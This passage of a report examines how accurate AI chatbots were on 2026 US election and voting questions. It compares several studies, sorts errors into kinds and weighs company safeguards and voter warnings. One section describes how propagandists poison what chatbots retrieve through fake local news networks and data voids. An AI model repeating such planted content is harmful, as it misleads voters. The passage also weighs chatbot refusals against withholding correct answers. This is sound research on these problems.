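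Even when the model retrieves good passages, it can combine them badly or drop a condition. A long list of links does not show that it avoided these errors. In the ISD study, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were the two most accurate models, but Gemini cited about three times as many sources as GPT-5.5. Government sources made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and 38% of Gemini's.

Comparing several models can help show whether wrong answers come from hard-to-find information or from how a model uses the information available. In Arizona, no model gave accurate and complete answers more than 70% of the time, and the models scored fairly close together. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that current information was hard for all of them to find. In Ohio, the models' rates ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests that some used the available information better than others.

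### Hallucinations and four other errors

In the strict sense, a hallucination is a false statement that the chatbot made up. People often use the word for any false answer, including one that came from a page the chatbot read or a rule from another year or place. The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of error may do nothing for the others.

| Kind of error | What the New York voter might read | Usual cause | Most direct remedy |
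|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The address of an early voting site that does not exist | The model filled a gap with plausible text | Search, or training to admit ignorance |
| Outdated answer | "Election Day is November 4" | Old training text or an old web page | Checking the date of each source |
| Answer for the wrong place | "You can use any early voting site in your county" (to a Brooklyn voter) | A rule from elsewhere in the state | Asking where the voter lives |
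| Incomplete answer | "Mail your ballot by November 3" | A missing condition or step | Checking the answer against a list of essentials |
| Faithful summary of a bad source | "Register by October 9" | An unreliable web page | Giving priority to official pages |

**Hallucinations** are hard to count, even in a careful study. The ISD researchers' category for "verifiably inaccurate" answers included invented requirements, deadlines, documents and contacts, but it also included answers that presented a conditional outcome as automatic. That error is closer to leaving out a condition than to inventing a fact.

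**Outdated answers** were once correct. VoteAmerica's *New York general election* page lists the November 4, 2025 election and gives a registration deadline ten days before it. The 2026 election is on November 3. A chatbot that applied the ten-day rule to 2026 would get the right deadline, October 24, but if it copied the 2025 election date, it would send voters to the polls a day late.

Something like this may have happened in the ISD study, where Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4, 2026. The researchers did not trace the source of the error. DeepSeek's model cited dates from the 2024 election 15 times and described the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 answers.

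Chatbots can also give outdated answers based on official pages. Arizona used to give voters five business days after a federal election to fix a signature that officials could not match, but a temporary law changed this to five calendar days through 2026. Five of the six models gave the old deadline. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election officials to check their own websites for outdated pages and PDFs, since chatbots may still be using them.

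Chatbots sometimes give **answers for the wrong place**, which are correct elsewhere but not where the voter lives. The Attorney General's office found the Brooklyn error in its own tests in 2024, and the even-year law makes room for more errors of this kind. A New York City voter could read that elections for local offices have moved to even years, which is true for many towns a few miles away but not for the city. More training would not solve this, because the missing fact is where the voter lives.

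It helps if a chatbot asks for the voter's address, but a voter who recently moved may give the new address while still registered at the old one. NYC Votes, the city's voter education program, listed October 19 as the last day to update an address to vote at the correct location. The official lookup avoids this problem because it searches the registration record.

**Incomplete answers** are true but leave out something the voter needs. One example is the advice to mail a ballot by November 3. *NYS Board of Elections Urges Voters to Mail Completed Ballots Early* (2026), a notice the state board issued before the June primary, explains that a postmark now shows the day the Postal Service processes an envelope, which can be later than the day someone drops it in a mailbox. A voter who mailed a ballot on the evening of Election Day could therefore miss the deadline. That voter could instead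 have handed the ballot in at a poll site in the county until the polls closed.

Leaving out an alternative can also make people give up too early. Warren County's *2026 Election Deadlines* poster lists October 24 as the deadline for requesting a mail ballot by mail or online, and November 2 as the deadline for requesting one in person. A voter who asked on October 25 and was told only the earlier date would not have known that there were still eight days to apply. An incomplete answer about same-day registration could instead make people wait too long. New York offered it only on the first day of early voting, according to Rock the Vote's *How to Vote in New York*, so someone told only that the state has same-day registration could show up on Election Day unregistered.

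The wording of a question affects what a chatbot leaves out. Utah asks mail voters to write four digits from an identification document on the ballot, but officials could still count a 2026 ballot without them by checking the signature. When the ISD researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and 4 of those 9 explained the signature check. A voter who does not know about a rule can only ask broader questions, such as "Where and when do I vote?"

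Incomplete answers may become a larger share of the problem as models improve. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that chatbots now avoid some of the obvious errors of earlier models but still give voters less complete information than state and local sources do.

Some wrong answers are **faithful summaries of bad sources**. What's on My Ballot's *New York 2026 Elections*, an unsigned web page, gives October 9 as the registration deadline, which probably reflects New York's old rule of closing registration 25 days before an election. Its deadline for requesting an absentee ballot, October 27, is three days too late. It also says voters can use any early voting site in their county, but omits the exception for New York City.

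There is no evidence that any chatbot relied on this page, but it looks trustworthy because it gives the correct dates for the primary, early voting and Election Day and refers readers to the State Board. A chatbot that checked the page's registration information against the board's calendar, and used the calendar where they conflicted, would get the answer right. Reducing a chatbot's tendency to guess would not stop it from repeating the page's registration error, because it would be drawing on a source.

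### How people manipulate what chatbots retrieve

Some people deliberately publish false information to influence chatbots. They can try to get it into the text that developers use for training, but this would have no effect until there is a new model. Publishing pages for chatbots to find through web search can work within hours. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported that US officials and researchers were concerned before the midterms that foreign rivals might "groom" chatbots in such ways.

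The method works best in a data void, a topic with few reliable pages. A search on such a topic may return only what the manipulator published. Breaking news often creates a void because journalists have not had time to investigate.

On October 20, 2026, a video that was probably AI-made falsely accused James Talarico, the Texas Senate candidate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim when NewsGuard tested them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI Overview supported the claim by citing pages that did not mention it. The article cautions that Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots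 without targeting them.

Other pages do seem to have been written with chatbots in mind. VisionHeight, an Israeli threat intelligence firm, found a network of fake local news sites, with names such as "Wolverine State Report", in at least 14 states, not including New York. The sites cited one another and repeated hundreds of times, with small changes, that a certain candidate was "the stronger choice" on housing, taxes or another issue. Johnson (2026) reported in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* that the sites also explicitly allowed the major AI companies to collect their pages.

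VisionHeight confirmed that Perplexity, an AI search service, had cited one of the sites as its first source for an answer. That shows the method can work, but one citation is little evidence of influence on voters. The firm did not identify who was responsible. A much larger operation, the Pravda network, has nearly 300 sites posing as legitimate news outlets. Decode39, an Italian news site, reported that 11 of them amplified a false claim about Ukrainian draft evaders. NewsGuard used that claim in a 2026 test of Claude.

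All of these cases involve claims about candidates or world events. Voting information is harder to manipulate because election offices publish so much of it. In the ISD study, 60% of citations in answers to ordinary voting questions went to government sources and about 25% to civic nonprofits. The researchers saw no sign of successful manipulation. But there can still be a brief data void. If a flood closed a poll site on the morning of Election Day, a false notice about its replacement might appear online before the county's notice.

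### What company safeguards can and cannot fix

OpenAI arranged for ChatGPT to use information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit, on registration, voting locations, deadlines and other practical matters, beginning in the fall of 2026. ChatGPT was also to show live vote counts from the Associated Press on election night. Anchor Change, whose author sits on the board of Democracy Works, called this the right kind of decision about sources.

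A reliable supply of current data should prevent many outdated answers and hallucinations about statewide dates. It would also keep a page like the one with the October 9 deadline out of the answer. But the model still writes the answer and can leave out a condition, such as the risk of a late postmark. It also can't find the right poll site without the voter's address. Any mistake in the supplied data could reach everyone who asks.

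Anthropic uses a banner that directs people to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service, when they ask Claude about registration, polling places or election dates. The banner gives voters a better source even if the model gets some details wrong. But it does not correct the answer itself, and a voter who finds the answer convincing may never follow the link. The system also has to recognize that a question is about voting, and it might miss one like "My ballot hasn't come, what should I do?", which does not mention registration, a polling place or a date.

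Refusing to answer prevents every kind of error in the table, provided that the chatbot recognizes the question, but it also withholds correct answers, including simple ones such as the date of the election. A refusal with a link to the State Board is close to what the guide recommends. Without a link, the voter may turn to a less reliable page. Anchor Change describes the dilemma for questions about candidates, where a company is paternalistic if it refuses too much and risks influencing the election if it allows everything.

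These measures do little to counter false news about a candidate. In September, Google and Microsoft announced safeguards for the midterms, and a month later their products repeated the claim about Talarico. A chatbot could instead warn users when it finds few reliable sources, as many search engines do. Access to good reporting also helps. NewsGuard audited three voice assistants and found that such access can prevent them from spreading false claims.

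The ISD study can't show how well the arrangements with Democracy Works performed, because the researchers collected their answers in June and reached five of the six models through developer connections that may lack the public apps' safeguards. The researchers did criticize such partnerships for concentrating on major national elections, which leaves primaries and local and off-year elections less protected. New York's local races may have benefited from sharing the November 2026 ballot with congressional races. Offices that the even-year law doesn't cover can still be on the ballot in odd-numbered years, when chatbot companies may pay less attention.

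## How often chatbots are wrong about voting

Researchers who tested chatbots on election questions in 2026 published failure rates from 0% to 90%. The lowest rate includes only false statements in answers to basic questions, such as how to register. The highest is for answers about elections more generally, and includes bias and poor sources as well as errors. Two of the larger studies found that about one in seven or eight answers on how to vote was false or outdated.

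### The first large test, in January 2024

The test at Columbia University in which four of five models missed Nevada's same-day registration was part of a broader study. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, gathered more than 40 election officials and AI experts. They asked the five models 26 questions and judged all 130 answers (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024, *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*).

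Raters found 51% of the answers inaccurate, counting an answer as inaccurate if more than half of the team rating it thought so. If one rater's objection had been enough, the figure would have been 63%. Raters also found 40% of the answers harmful and 39% incomplete. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most accurate, with about one inaccurate answer in five. Claude was inaccurate nearly half the time, and Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral were inaccurate more than 60% of the time.

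Some of the errors were glaring. Llama 2 told Californians they could vote by text message, which no state allows. When asked where to vote in a mostly Black part of North Philadelphia, Gemini said there was no voting precinct for that zip code.

The testers used connections meant for software developers, not the public chatbots. Meta called the analysis "meaningless" for this reason and said its public chatbot had answered most of the same questions by directing people to official information. That is a fair objection to treating Llama 2's score as the chatbot's, although voters can also use these models through other companies' apps. The models probably had no web search either. The 51% is therefore a useful baseline for measuring progress but little evidence of how accurate chatbots are in 2026.

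Every rater judged all five models' answers accurate on one question, which asked for evidence that the 2020 election was stolen. Angwin and colleagues suspected that the companies had added safeguards for that subject.

### Basic questions about registration and dates

The States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit, ran the most encouraging study of voting information. Its *AI and Elections* (2026) describes two rounds of questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview, the summary shown above ordinary search results. In September and October 2025, the researchers asked how to register to vote in six swing states and when those states' primary and general elections were. They found verifiable factual errors in 6.9% of 216 Google answers and 8.2% of 281 ChatGPT answers.

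In January and February 2026 they collected 402 more responses in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. They repeated the three questions and added others, including where to vote, how to vote by mail and who was running. This time they found no factual errors.

The published percentages imply that about 160 of the responses came from ChatGPT. At the earlier error rate, about 13 of them would have been wrong, so luck can't explain the improvement. But a 1% error rate could have gone unnoticed, since it would leave about a one in five chance of no errors in 160 answers. The change in questions and states may also have contributed to the improvement.

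The researchers checked whether each stated fact matched an official state website and recorded incomplete answers separately, so an answer could pass this check and still leave out something important. They also recorded whether each answer mentioned the state's election site, which they considered the best single measure of an answer's usefulness to a voter. ChatGPT mentioned the site in 39.4% of its answers.

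ChatGPT mentioned the state site in 88.2% of its answers about the nearest polling place, but in only 33.6% of its other answers. States United's explanation is that a chatbot without the voter's address can do little except refer them to the official lookup.

A missing referral is a less serious fault than a wrong date. A voter who learns the correct election date, November 3, can vote without visiting a state website. The referral matters most when the answer is wrong or incomplete, because the voter could find that out on the official site.

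### Google's switch to lists of links

On or around February 2, 2026, during the second round, Google's AI Overview began replacing its written summaries of election topics with lists of links. The summaries had averaged about 225 words. The new responses had nine words of text, "Here are top web results for exploring this topic", followed by the list. Summaries reappeared on some days that month, which suggests that Google was still adjusting the feature. Spot checks on other subjects still produced summaries.

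The change makes Google's 0% error rate hard to interpret, because a list of links contains no claims about voting that could be wrong. States United had also set up a Google account with a history of visiting websites that question election results, to test whether it would get different answers. All 79 responses to that account were lists of links, so the experiment could not show whether Google tailored its summaries to the user.

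When Google's summaries were replaced by lists of links, the recorded share of responses mentioning a state election site fell from 55.6% to 0%, because the lists had no text to recommend one. That drop overstates the loss to voters, since the average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, and in a private browsing session an average of 1.6 went to state government pages. But voters had to work out which link to trust.

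The researchers' test showed that the format had changed, and they asked Google's AI why. Its answer mentioned accuracy, hallucinations, publishers' concerns and making AI search easier to monetize. States United treats this answer as Google's own reasoning and warns about commercial pressure. But a language model has no special access to its maker's business decisions and may have just produced a plausible explanation, so its answer is poor evidence of why the format changed.

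### Questions about voting procedures

The ISD researchers asked harder questions in June 2026. They collected 2,400 responses to questions in English and Spanish, including questions built on false claims. The main results come from 900 of those responses, in which six models each answered 15 ordinary voter questions in English for each of ten states. Current and former election officials helped make the questions realistic. Examples included what happens if a voter forgets their ID, whether someone else can return a ballot, and how to fix a rejected signature.

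The researchers first wrote a full answer to each question from official sources. A language model then compared the chatbots' answers with it, and seven analysts made the final judgments. de la Fuente and colleagues sorted the answers as follows:

- **Accurate and complete (71%).** The answer was current and covered what the question asked.
- **Incomplete or unclear (16%).** The main point was right, but a voter who followed the answer could still run into trouble, such as a rejected ballot.
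- **Outdated (6%).** The answer gave old dates or a rule that had changed.
- **Inaccurate (6%).** The answer was false for some reason other than being out of date.

About 29% of the answers had some fault. The researchers say the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% of the total, could meaningfully mislead a voter. But by their definition, an incomplete answer could also cause someone to lose their vote, so the share of potentially harmful answers is between 12% and 29%.

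News coverage could blur the distinction between incomplete and false answers. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported that a new study had found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated. If this was the ISD study, more than half of those answers were incomplete rather than false.

Some false answers could have had serious consequences. Models' answers repeatedly suggested that anyone could return another person's ballot, although doing so can be a crime in some states. Several models' answers listed only registered Minnesota voters and notaries as eligible witnesses for a Minnesota absentee ballot, but since 2024 any adult US citizen can be a witness. A Minnesotan might have given up looking for a witness even though a visiting relative could have signed.

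GPT-5.5 answered accurately and completely 89% of the time in English, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. The other four scored much lower: Grok 4.3 (66%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (64%), DeepSeek V4 Pro (63%) and Meta's Muse Spark (61%). These differences are only approximate because the researchers asked each question once and collected Meta's answers by hand, but the 18-point gap between Gemini and Grok is too large to dismiss.

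De la Fuente and colleagues also found that models that cost more per answer tended to give more complete answers. They conclude that people who don't pay for a subscription are more likely to get poor guidance. The study can't support that conclusion, because all six models, including the most accurate, were the versions available free to consumers. It compared different companies' chatbots, not free and paid versions of the same one.

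The researchers chose the ten states partly because their rules had changed recently or were in dispute. They warn against reading the results as a national average, which would probably show fewer errors.

### The October 2026 study of seven products

A study published on October 26 better reflected what voters saw just before the election. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned it from Dewey Digital, part of the public affairs firm Dewey Square Group. It covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search products, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers copied their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions resemble what people type.

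In an October sample, 13.9% of chatbot answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, according to Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers judged that 5.9% of all answers, less than half of the faulty ones, could mislead a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline or skip a required step.

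Across all subjects, including candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error, and 10.9% had either a clear factual error or a misleading claim.

Error rates varied widely among the seven chatbots. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were false or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each chatbot supplied the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. Few voters would therefore encounter an error rate close to the overall 13.9%, since most of the chatbots did much better and two did much worse.

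Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes one of Claude's errors, in which it gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. For a voter who plans to act at the last minute, a deadline that is too late is usually more dangerous than one that is too early. Michigan voters who missed the real deadline could still have registered in person through Election Day.

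The study's error rates may be less precise than its headline number of 151,872 answers makes them look. That number covers every answer collected up to October, and most were not about voting rules. The announcement gives neither the number of answers the researchers graded nor the model versions. The organization planned to publish its full methodology after the election.

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) covered the subject for NPR the day before the election. NPR also tried five chatbots itself, and four of them listed candidates to vote for when pressed. Bot Mutiny noted that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, while Microsoft and Meta gave general statements.

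### Answers in Spanish

Chatbots gave worse answers in Spanish than in English in the ISD study. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, and the share of outdated or inaccurate answers rose from 12% to 18%. Most of the drop in accurate and complete answers came from an increase in incomplete ones.

All six models were less accurate in Spanish. GPT-5.5 fell 7 points to 82%, while DeepSeek fell to 40% and Muse Spark to 38%. Gemini, the second most accurate model in English, lost more than 20 points. Spanish speakers therefore could not have relied on good results in English to choose a chatbot.

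One of the largest gaps between Spanish and English answers was on a simple question, whether a person can vote by mail in their state. Only 42% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, 35 percentage points fewer than in English. The Spanish answers in the study were about as long as the English ones, so length doesn't explain the gap. Literal translations sometimes confused different things, such as a polling place and a county election office.

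Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found that chatbots gave a refusal, an error message or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were pages in Spanish. This part of their study covered just four questions in Arizona, Nevada and Texas.

The two studies together suggest that Spanish speakers were more likely both to get no answer and to get an incomplete one. Neither tested Chinese, Bengali or the many other languages New Yorkers speak.

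### Candidates, districts and election news

Chatbots were less reliable on who was on the ballot than on basic questions about how to vote. In States United's second round, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, and Google's written summaries did so in 44.4%. Every answer from either product about Arizona's race was incomplete.

The sample was small, and the percentages are consistent with 16 of 18 ChatGPT lists being incomplete. Arizona also had at least nine declared candidates, and others could still file. The same question should have been easier by November, when the ballot was final, though chatbots might still have left out third-party candidates. Thania Sanchez, who heads States United's research, told CyberScoop that a chatbot may name only the Republican and the Democrat, leaving voters to think nobody else is running.

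The Washington Post tested this closer to the election by asking six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county and analyzing more than 3,000 of the results. Even when candidate lists were final, the chatbots had to match each address to the right congressional district. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reported that 48% of the guides did not say which district the address was in. Of those that did, 22% named the wrong one.

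Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, misreads the share of guides that named no district as a "nearly 48-percent error rate". About 11% of all the guides named a wrong district, which is 22% of the 52% that named one. The guides that named none were still poor, because every voter had a House race on the ballot.

ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest district errors, but only because they usually named no district. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five. Some guides also included contests that did not exist. ChatGPT listed a US Senate race in Missouri, which had none that year, and Claude presented candidates for Wyoming state treasurer and schools superintendent as rivals for the Senate.

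In response, Amazon said it had found the cause of the errors and paused Alexa's ability to make voter guides. OpenAI said it fixes problems when it learns of them, and Anthropic pointed to its testing and safeguards. Google said its systems check AI Mode's claims against trusted data, and Microsoft said it was looking into the results. Perplexity declined to comment.

Forum AI, a company that uses experts to evaluate chatbots, reported the highest failure rate. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% contained at least one factual error.

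More than half of the election answers must therefore have failed because of bias or sourcing alone. Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, wrote that the tools were getting it wrong "nearly every time", but that treats every failure as a factual error. Bias is also harder to judge than a date, since reasonable experts can disagree about whether an answer is slanted.

The factual errors are still worrying. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported Forum AI's finding that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried mistakes. But the 36% error rate for election news doesn't show how often chatbots are wrong about a registration deadline.

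### False claims that chatbots usually reject

Chatbots did much better when a question contained a well-known falsehood. ISD asked five leading questions in each state, such as whether voting machines could be hacked or why a state refused to clean its voter rolls. The models refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. They endorsed it in 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. De la Fuente and colleagues write that this agrees with other research, citing the Brennan Center's *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation*.

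A test using foreign propaganda had a similar result. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that chatbots did "surprisingly well" on 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, although some of the AI summaries above search results warranted more caution.

Fact-checkers have written a lot about such claims, so a chatbot with web search can find many corrections. ISD's exceptions fit this explanation. Five of the six models failed to refute a question about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. The models were also better at rejecting specific stories about past fraud than vaguer suspicions.

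These results provide little evidence about how chatbots handle a rumor that began an hour ago. Gemini, which refuted most of ISD's false claims, repeated the one about James Talarico the morning after it appeared.

### Why the published rates differ

The table compares the main results. Only some of the rates concern voting information, and no two studies used the same definition of failure.

| Study | Time of test | Subject | What counted | Rate |
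|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angwin and colleagues | January 2024 | Voter questions, five models | Inaccurate, by majority of raters | 51% |
| States United, round one | September–October 2025 | Registration and election dates, six states | Verifiable factual error | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, round two | January–February 2026 | Basic voting and candidate questions, three states | Verifiable factual error | 0% |
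| Forum AI, reported by Bloomberg | Published May 2026 | Elections, four chatbots | Factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Same | Same | Same | Failure on accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | June 2026 | Voting procedures, six models, ten states | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| Same | Same | Same | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, Spanish | June 2026 | Same questions in Spanish | Outdated or inaccurate | 18% |
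| Same | Same | Same | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 45% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | October 2026 | Voting logistics, seven products | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| Same | Same | Same | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Published October 2026 | Voter guides, six chatbots, every county | Wrong congressional district | 22% of guides naming one, about 11% of all |

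The type of question probably matters most. States United and ISD both tested ChatGPT in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania in the first half of 2026. States United found no errors in ChatGPT's answers to basic questions in those states. A few months later, ISD asked Arizona voters' questions about rejected signatures, and ChatGPT's model was among the five that gave an outdated deadline. These questions involved a less familiar rule that had recently changed.

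A stricter definition of error can multiply the error rate for the same set of answers. Of the English chatbot answers ISD assessed, 6% were inaccurate, 12% were outdated or inaccurate, and 29% were faulty in some way.

The measured error rate also depends on which states a study tests. In the ISD study, 7% of answers about Georgia were outdated or inaccurate, compared with 28% for Ohio.

Differences between products can be just as large. OpenAI's model made fewer errors than Anthropic's in both the 2024 test and the October 2026 study, and more of its answers in the ISD study were accurate and complete. These consistent results make the difference more credible than a single test would. But chatbots can behave differently through developer connections than in the public apps, and their answers may also depend on who is asking. Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers studying how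 answers vary by user told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

Studies also differ in how they count refusals. A chatbot can't get a district or deadline wrong if it declines to answer or only provides links, so companies can lower a measured error rate by having their chatbots answer fewer questions. That may be sensible, but it doesn't make the remaining answers more accurate. Nix reported in September that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were starting to answer more questions about the midterms, so refusals that had protected voters earlier in the year may have become less common.

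Finally, companies change their chatbots. OpenAI and Amazon seem to have altered how theirs handle voter guides after the Post contacted them, so the Post's results were partly out of date by the time they appeared. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for continuous monitoring to benefit the public and policymakers. Repeating the same questions every month would also show whether chatbots were improving, which the separate 2026 studies can't do well.

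ISD's 12% and the 13.9% from October are the most comparable figures. Both count outdated and inaccurate answers to questions about voting, and they are close despite differences in products, states and months. In Kevin Greene's audit, 92 to 95% of practical answers were accurate, which implies a lower error rate of 5 to 8%. A reasonable estimate is therefore that between one in 20 and one in seven answers to English-language voting questions in 2026 contained something false or out of date.

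That would be a large improvement on 2024, when about 20% of GPT-4's answers were inaccurate. In 2026, only 11% of GPT-5.5's English answers had any fault, including omissions. The questions were different, but ISD's were not obviously easier.

### What the rates mean for one voter

A voter rarely asks just one question. Suppose someone asks five, about registration, ID, voting by mail, early voting and the polling place. If each answer has a 5.9% chance of being misleading and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one misleading answer is 1 − 0.941⁵, or about 26%.

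The errors are probably not independent, because the voter is likely to put all five questions to the same chatbot, which may be better or worse than others. The chatbot may also draw several answers from the same old web page. If each answer has a 5.9% chance of being misleading, the chance of at least one misleading answer is between 5.9% and 29.5%. It is 5.9% if either all five answers are misleading or none are, and 29.5% if no two errors ever occur together.

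The rate may not hold for each question, because it is an average over seven products and many questions. Asking for the date of Election Day, for example, is a much easier question than asking about the rules for a rejected signature. The calculation therefore overstates the risk for a person who asks five easy questions and understates it for someone with an unusual problem. Not every misleading answer leads to a lost vote, since the voter may check it, ignore it or already know better.

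Estimates of how many people are exposed also vary. Pew found that 8% of American adults had asked a chatbot about the 2026 election, and a poll described by Anchor Change found that 9% of voters had used AI to learn about politics or make a voting decision. But Schaul and Duncan cite a National Conference on Citizenship survey in which two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. The higher figure may include people who read an AI summary during an ordinary search. According to States United, 60% of adults say they read those summaries, and many of them might not think of that as asking a chatbot.

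### New York and newer models

None of these studies gives an error rate for New York. The state was not among the six in States United's study or the ten in ISD's. The October study covered 63 closely contested races across the country, possibly including some in New York, but its announcement doesn't list the races. The Attorney General's office tested New York questions in 2024 but didn't publish an error rate.

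The Post's review of voter guides covered every US county, including New York's 62. In New York, the Post found that Alexa wrongly listed Chuck Schumer's US Senate seat as up for election in 2026. Schumer won a six-year term in 2022, so the seat was not on the ballot. New York has only about 2% of the nation's counties, so the overall results are weak evidence of how well chatbots handled the state.

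ISD's results for states with complicated rules may be the best guide to New York. Chatbots did worst in Ohio, Arizona and North Carolina, where deadlines and procedures had recently changed and many rules had conditions attached. New York also had a new calendar for local elections, and its early voting rules differed between New York City and the rest of the state. The chatbots' error rate for New York could well be above Georgia's 7%, but nobody has measured it.

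Companies had also released newer models by Election Day. ISD tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June, but by the end of October OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra, Google had Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5. The models from the 2024 test, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, were several generations old. Free users don't always get the newest model, so some New Yorkers may still have been using the models ISD tested in June.

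Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, especially if they search more carefully, but the products tested in October, which voters were using weeks before the election, still made errors. OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships with Democracy Works did not prevent serious errors in the Post's test.

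## Whether warnings, labels and official sources protect voters

Chatbot errors and convincing fakes give voters good reason to check election claims, but advice to check helps only those who take it. The guide's practical argument rests on four premises:

1. Voters will see the advice.
2. They will follow it.
3. They will become better at separating true claims from false ones.
4. They will find the right answer at an official source.

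If, hypothetically, one in five voters saw the guide and half of them followed it, nine in ten voters would be no better protected than before, however good its advice was.

### Who sees the guide

No one appears to have published a count of the guide's readers or a test of its effect. Local news outlets carried the advice in the first few days. Katz wrote about it for the business press in Westchester County, and Bolt and Bullard covered it for public radio stations in central New York. People could learn the main points from these reports without opening the guide, so a count of visits to the Attorney General's website would understate the guide's reach.

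California offers a rough comparison because it mails voters an official guide to statewide ballot measures. Ash, Galletta and Opocher report in *BallotBot* that 89% of the California voters they surveyed in October 2024 had received it. Of those, 54% usually or always read it, 29% read only a few pages, and 44% found it clear. New York does not appear to have mailed its AI guide to voters, so a much smaller share probably read it. The California participants had volunteered for an online survey and were mostly well educated, which would tend to raise the figures. Even so, only 28% of them counted official documents among their sources of information, compared with 64% for social media.

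People who most need such advice may be the least likely to find it. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, voter guides can increase participation, but people with limited political knowledge use them least.

The office could measure the guide's effect by mailing it to randomly chosen households and later surveying both those households and others that did not get it. Without such a comparison, a fall in complaints could mean that voters had become more careful, that there were fewer fakes, or that people had stopped reporting them.

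### Whether voters follow the advice

After the California participants used an official source to answer questions about a ballot measure, the researchers told them they could keep using it and sent a reminder with a link three days later. Only 13% of those who had the digital version of the official guide opened it again before the next survey, which came about a week after the first.

A voter who needs a polling place has a stronger reason to check than someone who has just finished a paid survey, so more people would presumably visit the board's website. But they would first have to doubt the information they already have. The guide tells voters to be especially skeptical of emotional, shocking or surprising content, which is sensible for deepfakes. A registration deadline that is wrong by three days can look ordinary, so a voter could accept it without thinking of the guide.

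### Discernment and distrust

Researchers define discernment as believing true claims more than false ones. A warning can reduce belief in false claims without improving discernment, because it may also make people doubt true ones.

The numbers in this table are invented. Discernment is the percentage of true claims a voter believes minus the percentage of false claims they believe. The last column assumes the voter sees 95 true claims and 5 false ones.

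| | Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims | Discernment | Correct judgments out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 79 |
| Warning that improves discernment | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 80 |
| Warning that causes general distrust | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 61 |

Both warnings halve belief in false claims, but the one that encourages general distrust also makes the voter reject 19 more true claims for each additional false claim caught. The two warnings would look equally good in a study that measured only belief in fakes.

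A voter who doubts a genuine text from a county board loses only a few minutes if they then look up their polling place. Doubting a genuine recording of a candidate can do more harm, because the voter can't verify it with the board of elections and may vote on a mistaken view of what the candidate said.

### Experiments with warnings

*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found that warnings produced distrust. In the first of two experiments, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real video and half saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also read a warning that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

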